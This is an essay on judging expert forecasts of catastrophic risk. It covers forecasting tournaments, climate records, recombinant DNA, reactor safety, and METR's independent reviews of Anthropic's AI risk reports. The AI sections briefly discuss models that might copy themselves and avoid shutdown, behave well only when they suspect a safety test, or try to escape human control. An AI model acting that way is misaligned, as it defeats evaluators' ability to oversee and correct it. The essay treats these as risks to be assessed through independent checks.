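The experts therefore did not simply give higher numbers to every risk. Karger had thought they might, and took the groups' agreement about asteroids as evidence against it. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the groups gave similar answers where there were clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened. But some of the disagreement may reflect temperament and different views of how fragile the world is. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens, though knowing a lot about AI tells you little about nuclear weapons.

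### Why neither side moved

Four months of argument left the two groups about as far apart as before. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if the participants had been good Bayesians. A superforecaster who thought AI experts were even moderately good judges should have raised an estimate of 0.38% on learning that the experts said 3%, and the experts should have lowered theirs a little. By barely changing its estimate, each group treated the other's opinion as if its likelihood ratio were close to 1.

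Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when events were unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The extreme distant forecasts are weak evidence for this explanation. Many people who fear AI expect the danger to come from systems far more powerful than those of 2022, so even without any bias they would have made ordinary forecasts for the near term and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates of other people's worry are stronger evidence, because the organisers could check that these participants were wrong. But the participants may have been thinking of their friends. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing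 “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The lack of feedback also lets people give extremely low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million won't be embarrassed before 2100 unless the catastrophe happens. If Karger and colleagues are right about how people reason without feedback, outsiders should be less confident in both groups' numbers.

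Participants had a simpler explanation, that the debate was poor. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the arguing over 59 questions. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he saw only a small fraction of the participants. He said many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant, commenting on the announcement, remembered that feedback usually took more than a week and that most teammates were anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

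The prizes may not have helped either, since they rewarded participants for persuading others and for predicting what others would say, neither of which required them to change their own estimates. These complaints make the stalemate less surprising, but a later study with much better conversations ended in almost the same way.

Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour lower estimates of the risk. Among the AI experts, the five best at predicting other people's answers gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar explains that this may mean little, because superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew from years of discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what a group thinks, so the followers of Goldman's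 guru would also get top marks.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened. By the middle of that year, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

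Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests. Three covered sets of exam-style questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

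| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Progress was faster than both groups expected, but the experts were less surprised, and the ratios measure how much less. If the four results were independent, an outsider could multiply the ratios and get about 65. An outsider who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress would then be 98% confident that the experts understood it better. But the four results are far from independent, since a general advance in language models would improve all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is about 2.8 and the outsider's confidence should be 74%.

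The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, as AI Impacts would predict if people tend to join a field because they are optimistic about it. This optimism made the experts' forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. The experts' better record on AI could therefore come from insight, or from a general tendency to expect a lot from new technology that happened to give accurate AI forecasts for 2022 to 2025. Four tests and two climate technologies are too few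 to tell which explanation is right.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But the typical participant did not beat a forecast of no change, or one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, as is usual when forecasts are pooled, but it did not beat the forecast that extended the trend.

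### Exaggerating specialists and complacent generalists

Before these results, specialists and generalists each had a convenient explanation for the other's view. Generalists could say that specialists exaggerate because they spend their lives thinking about one danger and talking to people who share their fears. Specialists could say that generalists are complacent because they don't know the subject and have learned that dramatic predictions usually fail.

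If the AI experts had been exaggerating the pace of AI, AI would have done worse on the tests than they expected, but it did better. That removes one reason for discounting their fears, that they had fallen for hype. It doesn't show that their fears are accurate, since a person can be right about how capable a machine will be and wrong about whether it will kill anyone. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had seemed to deserve extra weight because of their record, but on questions like these they were only about as accurate overall as the experts.

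The charge of complacency has more support, at least about AI. Superforecasters did poorly, giving an average probability of 9.7% to things that all happened. They also expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. According to a leak Scott Alexander reported in 2023, training GPT-4 cost $63 million. The experts had expected about $65 million, which Karger thought would also prove too low.

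But underestimating progress explains only a small part of why the superforecasters were so much less worried about extinction than the experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high under the assumption.

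Superforecasters also treated AI as a priority for prevention. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put it second, behind nuclear war, only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention.

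The Institute also checked whether the most accurate forecasters were more or less worried than the rest, and found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk. This supports neither charge, but it is also weak evidence that no connection exists, because a score from 38 questions depends a good deal on luck. Suppose skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and being less worried would then appear as 0.15, which the Institute could easily mistake for chance with only 169 people. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, which should make the scores more reliable.

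### Looking for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with a single topic, AI risk. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned, most of them recommended by funders and others in effective altruism. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Because the organisers had picked people for disagreeing, the size of that gap is not evidence of what superforecasters or experts in general believe.

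The study is more useful as a test of whether shallow debate had caused the earlier stalemate. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, held moderated one-to-one calls and had to summarise each other's views, which Rosenberg and colleagues report they did well. The sceptics had started at 0.10% and the concerned group at 25%, so the groups did move slightly closer. But of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three were responding to the news rather than to the sceptics. They said they had changed their estimates because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

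The participants' main task was to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. For the promising ones, each person estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it occurred. A good question concerns an event that is reasonably likely to happen and would change people's minds a lot.

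One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance by 2030, so they didn't expect to learn much from the answer. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years went by without such a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

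Questions about economic effects and most AI capabilities did even less. This helps explain why the 2025 test results can't settle the argument about extinction. The two sides already expected fairly similar things in the short run, and both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species.

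The two groups also disagreed about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. Several sceptics objected to being called unconcerned. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another that it should prompt the same policies as a 25% risk.

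Participants on both sides said they would change their minds if people they trusted did. That can be sensible, because a trusted colleague's change of mind may be a sign of new evidence. But it also means that the 11 opinions in each group are considerably weaker evidence than 11 independent ones. And if everyone waits for the others to change their minds first, a group could keep its opinion long after the reasons for it had gone.

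### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the questionnaires, which go to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts come from a wider range of backgrounds than in 2022. The 277 who answered the Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. According to the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), experts and superforecasters on the panel rarely differ much, and when they do, the experts tend to expect more progress.

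In May and June 2026, the Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and they most often expected it to involve cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

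Superforecasters are slightly more worried than the experts about harm on this scale, so it is hard to call them complacent about AI in general. But the two groups' agreement doesn't extend to extinction. Forecasters can reason from past cases about the smaller harm, because other technologies have caused many accidents that killed 50 people. The 2022 groups also agreed where they had past cases.

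The panel also considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates of the risk that AI causes such a catastrophe, under different rates of AI progress up to 2030.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
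|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

That summary gives catastrophe figures only for experts, so we can't tell from it whether superforecasters have moved closer to the experts. In 2022, AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100, without any assumption about progress. The 2026 experts gave 10% even when they assumed that AI would match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. When they assumed slow progress, they gave 2%, about the same as the superforecasters' answer in 2022.

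The more likely reason is that the Institute asked different people, though opinion may have become calmer. An economist or think-tank researcher who follows AI counts as an expert by the panel's standards, but may have had little to do with the groups that supplied many of the experts in 2022. How much "experts" exaggerate compared with superforecasters seems to depend a good deal on who recruits the experts.

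Superforecasters have also changed their minds about how important AI will be. When the panel began in 2025, they most often expected it to be the technology of the decade, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. By 2026 their most common answer was the technology of the century. The share of experts giving that answer rose from 38% to 53% over the same period. A year of watching AI improve seems to have changed superforecasters' minds where months of argument in 2022 had failed, although this question is easier than the one about extinction.

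### Whether superforecasters are a neutral standard

Superforecasters have no stake in any one field and have shown that they can forecast, so people often treat them as referees. But they were selected too, for their skill on questions that would resolve within about two years. In one large comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Karger says most forecasting research also uses questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, so it doesn't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

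The tournament's participants were also self-selected. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and would rather do something more enjoyable. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters' medians were too high to represent superforecasters as a whole. The experts' medians may have been too low, since Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts preferred to spend the time preventing disasters. If so, the true gap between the two groups is wider than the one in the table. The many effective altruists among the experts would have had the opposite effect, by raising the experts' medians.

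Other people with good forecasting records are more worried than the superforecasters. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at about 30%, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Scott Alexander suspects that this is because Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about such risks. He may well be right, but an outsider still sees two groups of proven forecasters who disagree, and selection could plausibly explain either group's estimate.

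Superforecasters' underestimates of AI look more like a mistake about AI than a general habit of predicting little change. Such a habit would serve them well on most questions and badly on AI, but their record doesn't quite fit it. They expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was in 2024, and they would have scored better if they had predicted no change on every question.

Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since they could be both too high or both too low. The dispute matters most for precautions that one group's estimates would justify and the other's would not.

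A reader of the tournament's announcement proposed a better control group of academics and doctoral students who work on unrelated subjects and whose time is about as valuable as the experts'. They would have no forecasting reputation to protect and no career built on studying the danger. As the same reader pointed out, people who volunteer to argue for months about the end of the world would probably still be unusual, so the organisers would have to pay enough to attract those who would normally say no.

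## Evidence that does not rest on the experts' judgement

Temperature readings, experiments on laboratory mice and accident counts can provide evidence about a risk without depending on anyone's opinion of it, whereas even a perfect control group would only give an outsider more opinions to compare. This independent evidence can show whether experts were right, and sometimes whether they were biased in the direction their critics claimed.

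### What makes a check independent

Suppose toxicologists warn that a solvent causes liver disease, and a town's statistician checks this by comparing the medical records of workers who handled the solvent with those of similar workers who didn't. This check is independent for three reasons. The records could have shown no difference. The doctors who made the diagnoses had never heard of the warning, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the solvent. And the statistician gains nothing from either answer.

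The result is weaker evidence if any of these conditions fails. If the exposed workers are older, they will probably have more liver disease even if the solvent is harmless, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. If the town asks the toxicologists whether the records look worrying, it will mostly hear the original warning again. If the statistician works for a law firm that is suing the manufacturer, small choices, such as which years to include, could favour the firm's case.

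A check can easily fail the second condition without anyone noticing. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The staff know the models well, but surveying them collects the company's opinion rather than checking it. METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

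METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. Neither piece of evidence depended on what anyone at Anthropic believed.

Few checks fully meet all three conditions. A second laboratory with no stake in the solvent may still use the same strain of rat. Its work could reveal a careless measurement, but not a difference between rats and people. An outsider therefore needs to ask which of the experts' possible mistakes a particular check could have revealed.

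### When the evidence makes the opinion redundant

If an outsider has the evidence that the experts used, their opinion may add nothing to it. Philosophers call this screening off, a term from Hans Reichenbach's work on causation. Let D be the danger, E the evidence and O the experts' opinion. E screens off O from D if

P(O, given E and D) = P(O, given E and no D)

This means that once you know the evidence, the experts are equally likely to be worried whether or not the danger is real. Their opinion depends on the danger only through the evidence. Bayes' rule for both together is:

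odds after E and O = odds before × [P(E, if D) ÷ P(E, if no D)] × [P(O, given E and D) ÷ P(O, given E and no D)]

If E screens off O, the last bracket equals 1, and the odds are the same as they would be with the evidence alone.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a solvent is harmful. A study of exposed workers has an 80% chance of finding extra illness if it is harmful and a 10% chance if it isn't. A toxicologist who reads only this study warns 90% of the time if the study found illness and 5% of the time if it didn't. The study finds illness, and the toxicologist warns.

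| What the outsider counts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The warning alone | 5.4 | 57% |
| The study alone | 8 | 67% |
| Both, allowing for screening off | 8 × 1 | 67% |
| Both, as if they were separate | 8 × 5.4 | 92% |

An outsider who reads the study, hears the warning and ends up at 92% has counted the study twice. This mistake is easy to make because news reports often describe a study and then quote an expert who is worried by it.

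Screening off would also end the argument about bias, because the toxicologist's opinion no longer affects the answer.

Novices rarely get this far, because they would need everything that the experts' opinion rests on, including unpublished failed experiments and a feel for which laboratories do careful work. They would also need to know how strong the evidence is. The example supplies the 80% and the 10%, but working out such figures is a large part of experts' work. A novice who reads that 12 of 300 workers had liver disease doesn't know whether 12 is a lot, and if they ask a toxicologist, they are relying on expert opinion again.

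Some results need much less interpretation than others. Anyone can see whether a reactor has melted down, and most people can follow a graph of predicted and measured temperatures. Expert opinion usually still adds information beyond such results, but they are the ones a novice can use.

### A temperature record begun by a critic

The physicist Richard Muller, at the University of California, Berkeley, had publicly criticised a well-known reconstruction of past temperatures. He also took seriously a complaint by the blogger Anthony Watts that many American weather stations stood near car parks and air-conditioning units, which could make them read too high. In 2010 he helped found Berkeley Earth to recalculate the temperature record. A foundation run by Charles Koch, whose company has large oil interests, was among the early donors and gave $150,000.

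Critics suspected that climate scientists had chosen stations that showed warming, that growing cities had heated the thermometers, and that adjustments to the data had created part of the trend. Muller's team designed its analysis to address these suspicions. It used more than 36,000 stations, several times as many as the main existing groups used. When a station had been moved or given new instruments, the team split the station's record in two and used a statistical method to fit the pieces together, instead of correcting the readings by hand.

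Rohde, Muller and colleagues (2013), in *A New Estimate of the Average Earth Surface Land Temperature Spanning 1753 to 2011*, found that land had warmed by 0.90°C, give or take 0.05°C, between the 1950s and the 2000s, which was close to what existing research groups had reported. They also found about the same warming at very rural stations as at all stations, and about the same at badly placed American stations as at better ones.

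Before the results came out, Watts wrote that he would accept them even if they proved him wrong, but afterwards he objected to the methods.

This check does well on the first and third conditions. If the suspicions had been right, the rural stations would have shown less warming, and some of the people paying for the work would probably have been pleased. But Muller was less hostile than the story of a sceptic's conversion suggests. In 2004 he had written that he was concerned about global warming and thought carbon dioxide might contribute to it. Berkeley Earth also used many of the same thermometers as everyone else, so it tested what scientists had done with the readings more than the readings themselves.

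In 2012 Muller went further and said that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. He argued that a simple curve combining carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions fitted the record well, and that adding changes in the sun didn't improve the fit. This is weaker evidence, because many things besides carbon dioxide have increased steadily since 1753. An outsider impressed by the independence of the temperature record shouldn't give the same credit to everything Muller concluded from it.

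### Old projections against measured warming

Past projections are a better test of whether climate scientists exaggerate. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the measured temperatures.

But a temperature projection combines a model of how the planet responds to greenhouse gases with a guess about how much gas people will emit. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also tested how much warming each model predicted for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, and 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

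The best-known projection that passed only the second test is the NASA scientist James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, which showed the world warming roughly one and a half times as fast as it did. Much of the error came from assuming that the air would contain more methane and chlorofluorocarbons than it did. Chlorofluorocarbons are refrigerant gases that also trap heat, and governments agreed to phase them out because they destroy the ozone layer.

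The size of the correction came from estimates of what had actually changed in the atmosphere, so the modellers could not choose it to give themselves an excuse after the fact, as a suspicious outsider might think they had. The same method could also have shown that a model got the temperature right by luck.

Hausfather and colleagues had an interest in the result. Zeke Hausfather was a climate scientist who also worked with Berkeley Earth, and another member of the team, Gavin Schmidt, directed the NASA institute where Hansen had made the 1988 projection. The result is still hard to attribute to their interests, because the old projections were in print and other groups had measured the temperatures, so anyone who doubted the comparison could repeat it.

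If climate scientists had habitually exaggerated, most of their projections should have been too high. Hausfather and colleagues found no consistent bias in either direction in projections of average temperature. Brysse and colleagues' examples of understatement mainly concerned other things, such as ice sheets, so the two findings are compatible. An outsider therefore can't apply a single estimate of bias to everything climate scientists predict. Their good record on average temperature is weak evidence that their estimates of crop failures or migration are accurate.

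### The genetic experiments that scientists stopped

In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. Researchers usually put this DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had planned to use DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, and other biologists worried that bacteria carrying such genes might escape and infect people.

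About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could restart under precautions that matched its apparent danger, although nobody had measured the danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules the following year.

Researchers then tested the main fears. Volunteers swallowed the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which usually disappeared from their guts within days. At the NIH, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into the laboratory strain and gave the bacteria to mice. They chose mice because tiny amounts of polyoma infect them, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting infection if bacteria could pass on a virus this way. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some forms of the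 combined DNA infected mice when injected, but far less easily than the virus itself.

The NIH relaxed its rules from 1979 onwards. Berg (2008) wrote in *Asilomar 1975* that scientists had done countless experiments since the meeting and that, as far as anyone knew, none had endangered public health.

A long record without an outbreak is strong evidence that ordinary experiments rarely cause one. If one experiment in a million caused an outbreak, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first million, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of seeing none in ten million. The record is much weaker evidence about unusual experiments, such as deliberately making a flu virus spread more easily, because they make up a tiny part of the total.

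The scientists were therefore too concerned about most of the experiments the rules covered. Raising the concern may still have been reasonable, because many of them thought the risk was probably small but unknown, and a pause of some months was a small sacrifice for finding out more.

The case counts against putting great trust in testimony against interest. Berg and his colleagues gave a clear example of such testimony when they asked for restrictions on their own work. An outsider in 1974 would have been right to take their warning very seriously, but the danger turned out to be small. Although the group was probably sincere, it had no more data on the danger than anyone else. Its members may also have gained more than it seemed, since scientists who regulate themselves can hope to avoid regulation by politicians.

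### Reactor estimates and melted cores

Nuclear engineers erred in the opposite direction. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen for the US government, estimated that the core of an American reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, so Rasmussen's figure would imply about one such accident. But cores have melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), at Chernobyl (1986), and in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan (2011).

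| What to count | Number | Observed rate | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 times as high |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times as high |
| Accidents at American reactors | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times as high |

Three accidents are too few to determine the true rate. If Rasmussen's estimate were right for reactors everywhere, there would still be an 8% chance of at least three accidents. A rate of 1 in 5,000 would make exactly three about three times as likely as his estimate does, so the record is moderate evidence that he was too optimistic.

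One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they should count as one accident, just as a guru's followers should not count as separate witnesses. Counting five melted cores instead of three accidents would make the case look much stronger than it is, because the chance of at least five is only about 1 in 270.

The date of the calculation matters too. At the end of 2011, after about 14,500 reactor-years, the same three accidents gave a rate of 1 in 4,800. People tend to do this calculation just after an accident, when the rate looks worst. The choice of reactors can also change the rate. Rasmussen studied American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. On the other hand, the table leaves out partial melting at some small early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

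Rasmussen's team was right to draw attention to small leaks and human error when most safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks. A small leak and human error later damaged the reactor at Three Mile Island. The Fukushima accident was more like the invented case of the two pumps in one basement. The tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment low in the buildings, and several layers of protection failed together.

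Evidence of that danger existed before the disaster. In 2008 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site, which had defences designed for less than 6. The company commissioned further study but did not build a higher wall. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament blamed the disaster largely on collusion between the company, its regulators and the government. Someone had done the right calculation, but the decision about how to respond was made by a company with a great deal to lose.

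### METR's checks on Anthropic

Nobody can count past catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, so an outsider has to rely on checks of the developers' safety claims. In an August 2026 report on its own models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

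Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for that rating through a chain of claims: Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, their known faults should do little harm, severe unknown faults are very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the damage from most of the rest. The report also lists ways this argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise safety tests more often than Anthropic thinks. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it would pass even if it were dangerous.

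In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report's case far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

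That doubt limits how much the reviewers' agreement can reassure anyone. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that reviewers would agree with Anthropic 95% of the time if the risk is low and 70% of the time if it is high. Learning that the reviewers agree should lower the outsider's estimate only from 10% to about 7.6%.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the difficulty is general. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. If so, few of the available checks easily meet even the first condition, that the result could have gone the other way.

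Jurkovic and colleagues also worked entirely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Anthropic had chosen the evidence. The company could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. If Anthropic would have suppressed a harsh review, outsiders can learn little from the absence of one. A favourable review that was published is still as reliable as its reviewers, unless they softened it for fear of a veto.

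METR had much better access for its next assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress mainly with an index that combines many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

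Test scores don't depend on anyone's opinion about danger, so this part of the assessment meets the second condition well. METR's estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration is a judgement, and METR calls it very uncertain. Faster research matters to the argument about risk because people would have less time to notice and fix faults, though it is not a catastrophe in itself.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

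The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but think that Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the private evidence, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. As Cotra notes, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version dated November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, though on the basis of what it expected from future models.

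METR's independent check found Anthropic too calm about the speed of its research and roughly right about the immediate danger. METR's ties to AI companies give it reasons to be lenient, which affects how much each finding is worth. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR also depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, though it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment.

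METR, like other safety researchers, has reasons to be alarmed, so its staff may have found what they expected. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the team hadn't expected much acceleration. That makes the finding somewhat more credible, much as a critic's involvement did for Berkeley Earth's findings.

Redaction is the more serious limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the public cannot examine this evidence directly and has to rely on METR's judgement of it.

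Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. Outsiders have reason to be cautious about that reading, because METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It would be better to let more people see the evidence on condition that they keep it confidential, preferably people who don't share METR's ties. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk team, with no company veto over publishing their risk analysis. This improves METR's access but doesn't widen the range of people who can see the evidence.

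### A procedure for an outsider

An outsider who has to assess a field's opinion can combine these checks with the earlier ones, in this order.

1. Predict which way the experts are likely to lean, given who joins the field, who pays and what mistakes hurt their reputations. Write this down before looking at the evidence, because almost any pattern can look like bias afterwards.
2. Compare experts with different stakes, such as those in industry and universities. A gap shows that something besides the shared evidence affects their opinions, though it doesn't show who is right.
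3. Look for people who said the opposite of what their interests would suggest, and ask what they knew that others didn't.
4. Check predictions that have come due against a simple rule or a rival group, and work out how much the results could have told you.
5. Look for tests that meet the three conditions for independence, and note which of the experts' possible mistakes each test could have exposed.

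The early steps take little effort and help the outsider decide which tests to look for. The last step is usually the hardest, but when a good independent test contradicts a prediction about bias, the test should carry more weight.

Reactor safety is an example of how the procedure might work before the answer is known. An outsider in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, might have wanted to know how far to trust Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000.

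The Atomic Energy Commission commissioned the study while it was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and the engineers had never had feedback on how often cores melt. The outsider would therefore expect the study's estimate to be too low and too precise.

Physicists with less at stake had already examined the work. In 1975, a study group of the American Physical Society found that a draft had left out much of the long-term radiation dose from an accident, and so had underestimated later deaths from cancer. The error was in the predicted direction, but it concerned the consequences of a meltdown, not its probability.

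There was also testimony against interest. Three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in 1976 because they thought reactors were unsafe. They knew the equipment well, but they went on to work as consultants to critics of nuclear power, so they may have given up less than it first appeared. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation, provided better evidence. A review it had commissioned concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and the reviewers could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

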